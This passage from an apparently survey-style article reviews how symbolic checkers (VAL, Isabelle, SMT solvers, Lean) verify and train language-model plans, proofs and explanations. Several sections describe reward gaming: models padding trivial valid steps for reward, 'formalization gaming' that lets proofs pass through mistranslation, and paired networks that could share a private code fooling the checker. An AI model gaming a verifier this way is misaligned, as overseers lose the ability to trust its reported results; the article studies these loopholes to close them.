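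Across 11 domains, the small model did at least as well as GPT-5-mini and came within three percentage points of Gemini 3 Flash. The cost of choosing routines fell from $0.18 to $0.004 per task. But a successful run can include useless repairs, and a model trained to imitate that run learns those too. A run that omitted the wet-paint constraint could also pass VAL and enter the training set, unless the language model used for further filtering detected the mistake.

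### A reward for valid plans

Filtering ignores failed outputs, while reinforcement learning also uses them, by making them less likely. Belcamino and colleagues rewarded each plan according to VAL's report:

- +1 if the plan was valid and reached the goal
- +0.1 if it broke no rule but missed the goal
- −0.1 if a precondition failed
- 0 for a syntax error or any other failure

The model wrote three plans per task. The training method, GRPO, compares each plan's reward *r* with the others for the same task:

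advantage = (*r* − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If the three plans receive rewards of 1, 0.1 and −0.1, their advantages are about 1.39, −0.49 and −0.91. Training then makes the first plan more likely and the other two less likely. If all three fail in the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Belcamino and colleagues therefore started with a model already trained for one pass through the example plans.

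In the compact format, which omits timestamps and brackets, one pass of reinforcement learning with VAL raised the score from 51.9% to 78.1%, while three passes of ordinary training reached 72.2%. Blocksworld recovered from 4% to 92%, but Parking fell from 62% to 14%, and Rover and Briefcase stayed at zero. The reinforcement learning pass took about five times as long as an ordinary one.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, got large gains from a simpler reward of 1 for a valid plan and 0 otherwise. Qwen3-8B improved from 31.2% to 73.8% in Blocksworld and from 2.2% to 45.0% on TravelPlanner, after training on only 100 block tasks and 45 travel requests. They then added a small bonus for paying attention to the constraints:

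reward = (1 if valid, otherwise 0) + 0.001 × *D*

*D* measures how much the model's output probabilities change when the constraints are missing from the prompt. A model could earn this bonus by reacting to a constraint in the wrong way, so the bonus can't replace the reward for validity. The trained model's scores rose to 77.2% and 56.1%. It beat DeepSeek-R1 on travel planning, where R1 scored 12.2%, but not in Blocksworld, where R1 scored 98.2%.

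Zhang and colleagues similarly used the planner's verdicts to train their actor, judge and editor. Rewarding only solved problems led to many unfaithful problems.

### Why valid steps are not enough

Some methods check the reasoning step by step, because a verdict on a whole plan or answer doesn't show which step went wrong. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), a conclusion has to pass an SMT check before later steps can rely on it. The solver looks for a case in which the stated facts are true and the conclusion is false, and the step passes if none exists. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) gives the full reward only if every step passes.

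Rewarding valid steps creates a loophole, however. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol live in houses 1, 2 and 3, one person in each. The clues are that Alice lives in house 1 and that Bob doesn't live in house 2. A model might write these steps in order:

| Step | Valid? | New? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob lives in house 1, 2 or 3 | yes | no, it's true whatever the clues are |
| Alice lives in house 1 | yes | no, it repeats a clue |
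| Bob lives in house 3 | yes | yes |
| Bob doesn't live in house 1 | yes | no, it follows from the step before |
| Carol lives in house 3 | no | no, it contradicts an earlier step |

If the reward counts valid steps, the model can increase its reward by repeating the first clue. Rewarding the share of steps that are valid doesn't fix this, because 20 repetitions score 100%, while a real deduction might be wrong.

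*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) closes this loophole with a system called SPRING, which counts a valid step as novel only if it neither repeats a clue nor already follows from the puzzle's general rules and the earlier steps. This test can be too strict. In the example, "Carol lives in house 2" completes the puzzle but earns no novelty reward because it follows from where Alice and Bob live.

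SPRING's reward combines the answer with the reasoning:

```
base      = 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format + 0.60 × accuracy
reasoning = 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradictions
reward    = base + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × reasoning
```

Here "parsed" rewards output that the solver can read, "format" rewards output that follows the required layout, and "consistency" means that the steps fit the final answer. If the model's translations of the clues contradict each other, only the base reward applies. If every signal runs from 0 to 1, a correct answer with consistent but trivial steps earns 1.15, and one with the full novelty score earns 1.55. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.60, so good steps can't make up for it.

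Ali and colleagues tested SPRING on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles like the one about the houses but larger.

| Percentage of puzzles solved | Best result from rewarding answers only | SPRING without the novelty reward | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 61.4 | 73.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 |

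Without the novelty reward, three of the four models did worse than with a reward for answers alone, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking took an average of 35 steps to solve a puzzle, compared with 22 under the full reward. SPRING also beat answer-only rewards for all four models, by 5 to 11 points on law-school logic questions and by 8 to 16 points on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars.

This is good evidence for rewarding new deductions, but the experiment didn't include a reward for valid steps alone. The version without novelty still rewarded consistency and penalised contradictions. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, removing the contradiction penalty as well raised the score from 61.4% to 66.1%, so those two parts of the reward may have worked badly together.

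The solver also checks each step against clues that the model translated itself. If the model mistranslates the second clue as "Carol doesn't live in house 2", the solver will approve a deduction that Bob lives there. The mistranslated puzzle still has exactly one solution, so it also passes SPRING's test for a unique answer. Only the accuracy part of the reward, which depends on the correct solution, would reveal the mistake.

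### Running the trained model

Training reduces the number of attempts that a checker rejects. If all Logistics tasks were equally hard, Llama-3-8B would need an average of about nine attempts per accepted plan (1/0.11) before PDDL-Instruct and about 1.3 (1/0.79) afterwards. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the hardest would still take many more attempts. Verma and colleagues suggest combining their trained model with LLM-Modulo to reduce the number of feedback rounds.

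A high success rate doesn't guarantee that any particular plan is valid. Salas therefore still lets the checker decide whether to accept a plan after training, and the trained repair system of Mangannavar and colleagues stops early only when VAL accepts a plan. A checker can also alert users when tasks have moved beyond what the training covered. In Rover and Briefcase, VAL rejected all 500 plans, even though most had correct syntax and followed the rules.

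## How can a theorem prover check an explanation written in ordinary language?

VAL can check a plan because someone has already written the rules in a formal language. An explanation is usually a few sentences of ordinary language, so a language model must first translate it into logic, along with the premise and the conclusion. A theorem prover can then test whether the explanation and premise together entail the conclusion.

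Most tests of this idea use natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The explanation supplies the facts that connect them. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) introduces Explanation-Refiner, which uses the Isabelle prover to test explanations and a language model to rewrite the ones that fail.

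### From a sentence to a proof

In their main example, the premise is that a smiling woman is playing the violin against a turquoise background. The hypothesis is that a woman is playing an instrument, and the explanation is that a violin is an instrument. Explanation-Refiner handles this in six steps:

1. The language model turns each fact in the explanation into an axiom, a statement that Isabelle accepts without proof. Here the axiom is ∀*x*. Violin(*x*) → Instrument(*x*), which means that anything that is a violin is an instrument.
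2. The model turns the premise and hypothesis into a theorem. The premise supplies the assumptions and the hypothesis is the goal.
3. Isabelle reports syntax errors, such as missing brackets or undefined names, and the model corrects them in up to three rounds.
4. The model sketches in ordinary language how the hypothesis follows and which facts it needs, then writes the sketch as formal proof steps.
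5. Isabelle tests the proof.
6. If a step fails, the system removes facts that the proof doesn't need. It then prompts the model with the failed step, the error message and the facts involved, and the model rewrites the explanation.

The theorem looks roughly like this:

```
assume:  Woman(x), Smiling(x), Violin(y), Playing(e),
         Agent(e, x), Patient(e, y), ...
prove:   some x, y and e exist with Woman(x), Instrument(y),
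         Playing(e), Agent(e, x), Patient(e, y)
```

The letter *e* stands for the event of playing, the agent is whoever plays, and the patient is whatever they play. Splitting the sentence up this way means the proof doesn't need the smile or the background. The premise includes a woman playing a violin, and the goal follows from this and the axiom that a violin is an instrument.

*PEIRCE*, a later toolkit from the same group (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025), includes a short example of a rewrite. The premise was that an infant is crying in a crib, and the hypothesis was that a baby is unhappy. The first explanation was that a crying infant is probably unhappy. Isabelle found no proof because nothing connected "infant" to "baby", a link that a human reader would supply without noticing. The proof succeeded after the model added that an infant is a type of baby.

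### The results from 2024

The experiment used 300 problems from three datasets. The e-SNLI problems describe everyday scenes and have one-sentence explanations. QASC and WorldTree contain multiple-choice science questions, with explanations of about two sentences in QASC and up to 16 in WorldTree. People wrote the original explanations, and five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, then had up to ten rounds to improve them.

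With GPT-4, the share of explanations that Isabelle could prove valid rose from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, from 12% to 55% on QASC and from 2% to 37% on WorldTree.

Many proofs failed because the translation contained syntax errors, and a proof also counts as failed if Isabelle runs out of time, so the low starting figures don't mean that people had written that many invalid explanations. A study that uses a similar Isabelle pipeline takes a majority vote over several runs because the same file can produce different results (*Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026)). A failed proof may therefore be weak evidence about the explanation, although a successful one does show that the formulas are valid.

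Quan and colleagues also tested how much the translation into logic mattered by having GPT-4 do all of it while the other models still sketched the proofs and rewrote the explanations. Llama 2's success rate on e-SNLI rose from 7% to 65%, so most of its failures there came from translation. GPT-3.5 was already a better translator and gained only about five percentage points on the two science datasets.

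The science hypotheses all came from correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often the loop would find a proof for a wrong answer. The loop could find one by adding false facts until the proof succeeds.

### Better translation and better proof sketches

The successor, Faithful-Refiner, changes both the translation and the proof search. In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) have the model parse each sentence's grammar before formalising it, so that it assigns the agent and patient correctly. Faithful-Refiner also checks for contradictions and overly broad quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some").

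Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool then sends the theorem to several automated provers. If none of them finds a proof, the language model extracts simple if-then statements from the explanation, and a symbolic maths program derives what follows from them. For example, if rain makes the grass wet and wet grass keeps the children indoors, then rain keeps the children indoors. The model uses these results to sketch a proof, and the provers try to prove each step. The first step they can't prove goes into the next prompt.

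The table shows the percentage of explanations proved valid, with the average number of rounds in brackets.

| Model and system | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Explanation-Refiner | 71 (3.6) | 26 (4.4) | 13 (4.2) |
| GPT-4o, Faithful-Refiner | 89 (1.5) | 79 (3.2) | 56 (3.9) |
| DeepSeek-V3, Explanation-Refiner | 69 (2.8) | 38 (3.7) | 31 (4.5) |
| DeepSeek-V3, Faithful-Refiner | 95 (1.5) | 90 (2.5) | 73 (3.6) |

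The new system, Faithful-Refiner, did much better in fewer rounds, but the comparison may overstate the improvement. With the old system, GPT-4o scored lower on all three datasets than the older GPT-4 had in 2024. Measured against those 2024 scores, the lead of GPT-4o with Faithful-Refiner falls to 5 points on e-SNLI, 24 on QASC and 19 on WorldTree.

Telling the model which proof step failed helped, especially with long explanations. When GPT-4o was told only that the proof had failed, its score fell from 89% to 83% on e-SNLI and from 56% to 17% on WorldTree.

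To measure how faithful the formalisation was, the researchers used fixed rules to turn each formula back into a sentence and calculated its cosine similarity to the original sentence, a score that is higher when two sentences are closer in meaning. Faithful-Refiner averaged 0.79, 0.78 and 0.60 on the three datasets, compared with 0.67, 0.57 and 0.42 for the old system.

This is a coarse measure. In their own example, a complete translation of a sentence about a boy inside a building scored 0.93. A translation that left out the building still scored 0.81, higher than the average for any of the three datasets.

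PEIRCE, the toolkit from the crying infant example, also has critics that score an explanation's style and plausibility. One counts the new concepts an explanation introduces, another estimates how plausible its if-then links are, and a third detects hedging words such as "might". In an example where a cat chases a bird, GPT-4o's explanation of why the bird flew away introduced six new concepts, while its explanation of why the bird caught a worm introduced nine and hedged more. These scores can help choose between two explanations, but they don't guarantee that either is correct, and the plausibility and hedging scores come from trained language models.

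### Checking each step of a chain of reasoning

Models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and one bad step can undermine everything after it. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, present a system, VeriCoT, that checks the steps in order:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula for an SMT solver.
2. The solver tests whether the formula contradicts the statements accepted so far.
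3. If it doesn't, the solver tests whether those statements entail it.
4. If they don't, the language model proposes extra premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The solver discards any that cause a contradiction and tests whether the rest make the step follow.
5. A language model judges whether the added premises are acceptable.

In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step in the reasoning is that Charlie is at most 18. That doesn't follow from the birth year alone, so VeriCoT adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The next step is that anyone 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies. This follows from a broader rule in the source document, which covers everyone under 21. The conclusion that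 Charlie qualifies then follows from these steps.

Feng and colleagues say that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the reasoning had put Charlie's age at 15 or less. But their formula for the premise sets only an upper limit on his age, so it's consistent with Charlie being 10. VeriCoT should instead label the step "ungrounded", its term for a claim without enough support.

The table shows results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasoning on artificial rule puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA). The last row is calculated from the published figures.

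| Percentage | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed | 45.2 | 25.3 | 15.2 |
| Correct answers among chains that passed | 94.1 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| Correct answers among chains that failed | 61 | 80 | 79 |

Passing the check was a strong sign of a correct answer in the artificial puzzles, but a weak one in medicine and law. Most chains in each domain failed, including many that led to correct answers. Explanation-Refiner, adapted to the same task, passed even fewer, at 14.8%, 1.5% and 6.8%.

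When Claude revised its reasoning using VeriCoT's full feedback, the verification pass rates rose to 60.6%, 36.9% and 23.0%. Overall accuracy barely changed, falling by about two points on ProofWriter and one on BioASQ and rising by one on SARA.

### One claim at a time

*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the translation by making the model write short claims in a fixed format, such as "Alice, pet, Cat". The paper applies this method mainly to logic puzzles. A program keeps a grid of the remaining possibilities, rejects any claim that contradicts an earlier one and crosses out the options that each accepted claim rules out. A second version adds a hint naming the undecided cell with the fewest options left.

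On 35 ZebraLogic puzzles, Claude Haiku solved 28 with SymStep's checks and 34 when it also received hints. It solved none when it answered directly or reasoned without SymStep. Those zeros are hard to believe, because some puzzles had only two houses. The program that read the answers had also failed on another model's output, so formatting may explain some of the zeros.

The hints helped more than the contradiction checks. On six puzzles, hints alone led to a correct solution every time, while reporting contradictions without hints did so 72% of the time. Haiku rarely contradicted itself but often got stuck. Lists of allowed commands had a similar effect in the text adventures described earlier.

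SymStep tests each claim against earlier claims, not against the clues. In the earlier puzzle about Alice, Bob and Carol, one clue was that Bob doesn't live in house 2. SymStep would still accept "Bob lives in house 2" as the first claim, because there are no earlier claims for it to contradict.

### Separating bad reasoning from bad translation

When a step fails a formal check, either the reasoning or its formal translation may be wrong. In *SymDiag*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to tell which by having a language model write two versions of the reasoning in Prolog, a logic programming language. The model translates the text directly for one version, and for the other it first restates each step more strictly to expose hidden assumptions.

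An auditor compares the two. If they disagree, or if the failure disappears after a small rewording that still fits the text, SymDiag attributes the failure to the translation. Otherwise it attributes the failure to the reasoning and gives evidence, such as a counterexample in which the earlier statements are true and the new step is false. Over several rounds of auditing, the share of outputs that passed rose from 53.4% to 81.4%, mainly because translation errors fell from 20.1% to almost none.

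The researchers tested SymDiag on 240 chains of reasoning that people had checked. Its F1 score for identifying defective reasoning was 70.7%, the highest of the methods they compared. They call a chain "faithful" if its answer is correct and its reasoning has no verifiable defect, whether or not it reflects the process that produced the answer.

The two translations aren't fully independent, because the same language model writes both and can mistranslate a sentence the same way twice. The model also does much of the auditing. A chain passes if all its steps pass in either approved version, so a mistake in just one version may let a faulty step through.

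### Formalising only what a program can check

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) leaves part of the reasoning in ordinary language. A language model first rewrites the reasoning as a list of labelled steps. A program then redoes the calculations, tests the constraints it can execute and confirms that each step relies only on earlier ones. Next, a language model audits the remaining inferences one by one. If the audit or any test fails, the original model gets a description of the error and tries again, up to five times.

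The table compares VeryTrace with Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions to check its own draft. Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking filled every role.

| Percentage | AIME maths | Robot planning | Family relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with no verification | 83.3 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
| Correct with Chain-of-Verification | 86.7 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
| Correct with VeryTrace | 90.0 | 89.3 | 70.0 |
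| Calculation steps checked by a program | 81 | 62–71 | 3 |
| Constraints checked by a program | 11 | 36–43 | 1 |

VeryTrace had its clearest lead in robot planning, where a program could do much of the checking, and no lead on family relationships, where a language model judged almost everything. The AIME difference, 90.0% versus 86.7%, is one problem out of 30, which is too small to settle much.

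VeryTrace, which is only partly a symbolic checker, accepted 9.7% of the wrong solutions and rejected 11.4% of the right ones in a separate set of school maths solutions. If 40% of a model's solutions were right, about 14% of those VeryTrace accepted would be wrong.

### Four bad explanations that pass

A proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the formulas. In the violin example, Isabelle could prove the hypothesis from any of these explanations:

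| Explanation | Why the proof succeeds |
|---|---|
| Anything a person plays is an instrument | The fact is false, since people also play football, but it entails the conclusion |
| Nobody ever plays a violin | It contradicts the premise, and a contradiction entails anything |
| A woman playing the violin is playing an instrument | It restates what the proof was supposed to explain |
| Some instruments are violins | The model mistranslates it as "all violins are instruments" |

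Explanation-Refiner does not test whether the facts in an explanation are true, so people read the explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had successfully revised. They found false facts only on QASC, in one of GPT-3.5's explanations (2.27%) and one of GPT-4's (1.82%). The paper's example is the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false because snakes are tetrapods. False facts might be more common if the model had to defend a wrong answer.

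In Faithful-Refiner, a language model compares the quantifiers with general knowledge, which should catch a claim such as "all animals are mammals". Removing this check changed DeepSeek-V3's three pass rates by at most three points, and two of them went up. But in a hand-checked sample of GPT-4o's formalisations for QASC, 23% had a quantifier error without the check, compared with 7% in a version that kept the check but lacked syntax repair. A system can therefore prove about as many explanations while making many more quantifier errors.

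VeriCoT and VeryTrace also use a language model to judge added assumptions. VeriCoT's judge approved 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises, but these approval rates don't measure how often the judge was right.

Contradictions are the easiest problem to test for symbolically. Faithful-Refiner replaces the goal with "False" and runs the provers again. If they find a proof, the axioms and the premise can't all be true. This test would catch the claim that nobody plays a violin. VeriCoT, SymDiag and SymStep also test for consistency, but the published description of Explanation-Refiner includes no such test. If Faithful-Refiner's provers find no contradiction within the time limit, there may still be one.

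An explanation that just restates its conclusion can be true and logically valid, so these tests don't exclude it. Removing unused facts doesn't eliminate the restatement, because the proof uses it. PEIRCE's critic for new concepts would even favour such an explanation, since it introduces none. Human readers of Explanation-Refiner's output found no trivial explanations on e-SNLI and only a few elsewhere, mainly on WorldTree. The novelty reward used to train models on logic puzzles targets a similar problem, but none of these systems has an equivalent formal test for ordinary explanations.

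VeriCoT can also add a premise identical to the step it is meant to support. This is harmless when the premise comes from the question, as Charlie's birth year does. But if the premise comes from common sense, only the language model's judgement prevents a circular argument.

Some errors in translating an explanation into the prover's language only make a proof fail. Others, such as invented axioms and contradictions, let a proof succeed when it would fail with a faithful translation. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) calls these errors "formalization gaming", a term that describes their effect and doesn't imply that the model intended them.

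Mistranslation may be more common when the reasoning is wrong, which is when a check is most needed. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had handled 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Sometimes a student's mistake wouldn't compile in Lean, and the system's repair loop corrected it so that the file would, despite a prompt to preserve the student's meaning. The repair loop in the wet-paint example could go wrong in the same way.

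VeryTrace reduces one form of this bias by extracting the facts and constraints from the question before the translator is given the reasoning. This makes the translator less likely to leave out a constraint that the reasoning violates. Without this separation, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 88.4% on a set of small planning tasks but rose by about one point on family relationships.

For maths problems with a single correct answer, a prover can expose some mistranslations. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tries different answers in the same formal statement. If Lean proves two of them, the statement can't be a faithful translation. When open models did the translating, Lean proved at least one answer for 46% of the statements and two different answers for 5.4%, or about one in eight of the statements with a proved answer.

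Two language models then classified the flagged statements, and both labeled 83% of them unfaithful. Both initially labeled another 17 statements faithful, and changed those labels only after being told that Lean had proved two different answers. The method still misses any mistranslation that allows only one answer, even if that answer is wrong.

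## How can an explanation be tied to the plan or proof it describes?

Explanation-Refiner and similar systems start with ordinary sentences, and much of their difficulty comes from translating those sentences into logic. When a plan or proof already exists in formal notation, a program can instead take the content of the explanation from it, and a language model only puts that content into words. The explanation should be faithful to the plan or proof unless the model misreads the question or misreports the answer.

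### Why this action and not that one?

People who question a plan usually have an alternative in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) collected 168 questions from 15 people about plans in three scenarios. About 90% of the questions were contrastive, meaning that people wanted to know why the plan did one thing rather than another. Most often, in 75 questions, people asked why an action was in the plan at all. In another 35, they asked why the plan used one action at a certain point instead of another.

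A planner can answer these questions by trying out the alternative. Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, describe the procedure:

1. Translate the question into a constraint.
2. Add the constraint to the formal problem.
3. Run the original planner on the constrained problem.
4. Use VAL to check the new plan against the original problem.
5. List the actions that stayed, disappeared or were added, and the difference in cost.

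In the prototype, the user picks the question from a form. A language model can take over the translation at the start and describe the comparison at the end.

Krarup and colleagues write Π × φ for the original problem Π with the constraint φ added. They require every plan for Π × φ to be a plan for Π that also satisfies φ. One way to force an action into the plan is to give the action an extra effect, such as a new fact "done", and add that fact to the goal.

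Take the earlier problem in which block c is on a, block b is beside them on the table, and the goal is on(a, b). This time there is no wet paint. The planner returns:

```
unstack(c, a), put-down(c), pick-up(a), stack(a, b)
```

The user asks why c goes on the table and not on b. The constraint is that stack(c, b) must replace put-down(c) as the second step, and the planner now returns:

```
unstack(c, a), stack(c, b), unstack(c, b), put-down(c), pick-up(a), stack(a, b)
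```

All four original actions remain, with two more added. A language model could report that putting c on b would take two extra steps, because c would have to come off again before a could go on b. The comparison gives the number of extra steps, but to check the reason, a program would also have to look up the rule that stack(a, b) requires b to be clear.

The comparison can leave out a lot, as a warehouse example from Cashmore and colleagues shows. Two robots deliver two pallets, and the original plan takes 20.003 time units. The user asks why one robot, Tom, drives away from a shelf without picking up the pallet there. In the planner's new plan, Tom picks up the pallet but puts it straight back down, and the plan takes 23.504 time units. The user then asks why Tom didn't deliver the pallet, and the resulting plan takes 21.505.

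The original plan is faster than both alternatives, but the user still has to work out why. The likely reason is that, under the action rules, a robot can't scan a shelf while holding a pallet and can unload only onto a scanned shelf. Tom therefore has to visit the destination empty-handed to scan it before delivering anything there.

The answer also depends on how well the planner handles the alternative. If it returns a valid but needlessly long plan, the user's suggestion looks worse than it is. If it returns no plan, the alternative may still be possible. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) raises this problem for systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change, where no method can always decide whether a plan exists. Sarwar looks for a proof, within set bounds, that the goal is unreachable.

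### Talking about conflicting goals

Users also ask about goals that a plan leaves out. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat system for these questions. In its small example, a parent wants to shop, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but cooking and the match are at the same time.

A planning program computes two kinds of set. A conflict is a minimal set of goals that no plan can achieve together, here {cooking, match}. A correction is a minimal set of goals to give up so that a plan can achieve the rest, here either {cooking} or {match}. Every correction contains at least one goal from every conflict.

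Suppose the current plan includes the match, and the parent asks how to find time to cook dinner. GPT-4.1-mini classifies this as a "how" question about the cooking goal. The program returns {match}, and another call to GPT-4.1-mini turns that into advice to cancel the match. The system handles six types of question, including why a goal is missing and what would happen if the user insisted on it. It also shows users how it understood their question.

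In the user study, 131 participants planned a family's afternoon from 19 activities with 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. Each activity was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find a feasible combination with the highest total. One group used the chat system, while the other picked questions from a fixed list and received answers in template sentences.

| | Chat (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
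|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Average time, minutes | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant. The scores varied so widely that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost two points in favour of chat to about one in favour of templates. Chat users did rate the explanations significantly more helpful. They typed fewer questions partly because a single question, such as whether any other goal would fit, could trigger many queries to the planning program.

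In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, but this may be because more motivated people do both. The experiment had no group without explanations because an earlier study had found that conflict explanations helped.

Unlike a template, a language model can misreport a conflict. On this evidence, the chat system made the explanations more pleasant to use but didn't clearly improve the plans, so it is worth the risk mainly where people would otherwise not ask questions.

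### A copilot that never proposes a plan

*A Natural Language Copilot for Interactive Plan Space Exploration*, by Horn and Gnad, introduces PlanCopilot, a chat interface for an existing tool called PlanPilot. PlanPilot reasons about all the plans for a task up to a chosen length. It can count them, list the actions that appear in some plans but not others, and calculate how many plans would remain if the user required or banned an action. ChatGPT-5.4 turns the user's questions into PlanPilot commands and describes the results, but it never proposes or counts plans itself.

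In one session with five blocks, the user asked which decision was the most restrictive. PlanPilot's figures showed that stacking b on e at step 8 would leave only one possible plan. For common questions like this, the prompt specifies which commands to send, so that two phrasings of the same question should get the same answer.

Ten volunteers, only one of whom had heard of automated planning, did 12 Blocksworld tasks with both PlanCopilot and PlanPilot, half of them starting with each tool. They solved all 12 tasks with PlanCopilot and an average of 9.5 with PlanPilot alone, and their average total time was 16 minutes with PlanCopilot and 45 without it. The failures with PlanPilot alone came from syntax errors and crashes, so the study mostly measures the benefit of not having to type commands like `+~occurs(action((stack,a,b)),4)`. It did not test a language model without PlanPilot, so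 it can't show how much PlanPilot improves the answers' accuracy.

Both research groups justify this division of labour partly by arguing that language models plan unreliably. That argument is weaker now, because Corrêa and colleagues found that the strongest models rival the best planners. But users still need the symbolic program for claims about every possible plan, for example that only one plan remains or that no plan includes both cooking and the match.

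### Where errors can still enter

Errors can first arise when the question is translated. In the blocks example, the user asked why c goes on the table. A translator might take this to mean that c should never go there and ban put-down(c) throughout the plan. That recreates the unsolvable wet-paint problem, so the answer changes from "two extra steps" to "no plan exists". Both answers are faithful to the planner's output, but only the first answers the user's question.

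Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions from their study by hand and found that the model had correctly identified both the question type and the goals in 91. This figure covers only goals already in the system, because the researchers had switched off the component that translates new goals into temporal logic so that everyone would work on the same task. PlanCopilot made a translation error when one tester switched to German, confusing the removal of a requirement to use an action with a ban on that action.

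A system can also choose the wrong tool. In the chat study, some questions needed a new calculation, but the system sent them to the model that words the answers, which had only earlier results. PlanCopilot's recipes reduce this risk for the questions they cover.

Even when the right tool returns the right data, the model can misreport it. PlanCopilot once gave a number that didn't match PlanPilot's output. When users asked which choice would leave the most solutions open, it sometimes picked one that left fewer open than another on the list. Horn and Gnad report that users could correct these errors by asking a follow-up question, but that only works if the user notices the error. They suggest repeating important queries or making the model quote PlanPilot's figures exactly. A program could also pick the best option and insert the figures itself.

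Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure how often their system's final answers were correct. With 224 conflicts, the model often has to select or summarise, so an answer can mislead even if every conflict it mentions is real.

### From record to words and back

One way to test the wording is to see whether a reader could reconstruct the record from it. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) automate this test in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*. Their certificates are records that justify a verification result, such as a path showing that a business process can reach a particular state. One small neural network turns the certificate into an explanation, copying the names of states from it. Another network reconstructs a certificate from the explanation alone, and a symbolic checker compares it with the original fact by fact.

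If *C* is the original certificate, *C′* is the rebuilt one, and *F* extracts the set of facts from a certificate, the scores are

soundness = |*F*(*C*) ∩ *F*(*C′*)| / |*F*(*C′*)|

completeness = |*F*(*C*) ∩ *F*(*C′*)| / |*F*(*C*)|

Soundness here is the share of rebuilt facts that were in the original, and completeness is the share of original facts that were rebuilt.

In one example, a certificate with eight facts describes a path that leads into an endless loop. The explanation leaves out one state on the path, and the second network rebuilds the other seven facts correctly. Soundness is 7/7, or 1, and completeness is 7/8, or 0.875. In another example, the explanation lists the state RegCheck where TransactionLog should be. The rebuilt certificate has eight facts, seven of them correct, so both scores are 7/8. The incomplete explanation passes, but the one with the wrong state fails because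 passing requires a soundness of 1.

The researchers tested the method on 420 certificates from financial compliance. For comparison, they had four general models explain and rebuild the same certificates in all 16 pairings. The best pairing used Claude Opus 4.5 for both jobs.

| System | Explanations that passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Small networks, best single setting | 61.7 |
| Small networks, choosing among 37 settings | 90.0 |
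| The same, with sentence patterns not used in training | 82.4 |
| Best pairing of general models | 76.1 |

The 90.0% depends on extra attempts. For some kinds of certificate, the system tries all 37 settings and keeps the explanation whose rebuilt certificate recovers the most facts. The general models had one attempt per pairing, and they did better than the small networks when those were limited to a single setting. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the extra attempts are a practical advantage, since 37 runs of the small networks take about 0.2 seconds and 37 calls to a general model would take about six minutes. That's a good argument about speed, but the comparison doesn't show that the small networks write more faithful explanations when both get the same number of attempts.

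The checker also requires exact spelling. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on one certificate because it wrote "CounterPartyExposure" with a capital P, an error unlikely to mislead a reader.

The second network also makes mistakes, so 3.6% of correct reference explanations failed the test. The researchers therefore call 90.0% a lower bound on faithfulness. That holds only if few bad explanations pass, and two networks that learned together could share an error that lets bad ones through. For example, if the first network always described the loop as the path leading to it, and the second always reversed that mistake, the rebuilt certificate would be correct but the explanation would mislead a person.

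The researchers looked for a private code of this kind by altering explanations before the second network read them. The pass rate fell from 61.7% to 6.2% when they shuffled the words, to 17.1% when they swapped two state names, and to zero when they replaced the content with random tokens. This shows that the second network relies on the words and their order, but not that it understands them as a person would. Two networks that consistently swapped the loop and the path would also fail on shuffled words.

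The general models' results suggest that shared habits matter. Models paired with themselves averaged 73.7%, and mixed pairs averaged 69.7%. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that each model has its own conventions for explanations, which other models sometimes misread. For larger versions of their own system, they propose training the second network on text written by people, or replacing it periodically, so that the two networks can't adapt to each other.

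The test also covers only claims that fit the certificate's format. If an explanation added that a path was optimal, the second network could not record that claim in the certificate, so the checker would never test it. The small networks are unlikely to add such claims because they learned from fixed templates, but a general model writing freely might.

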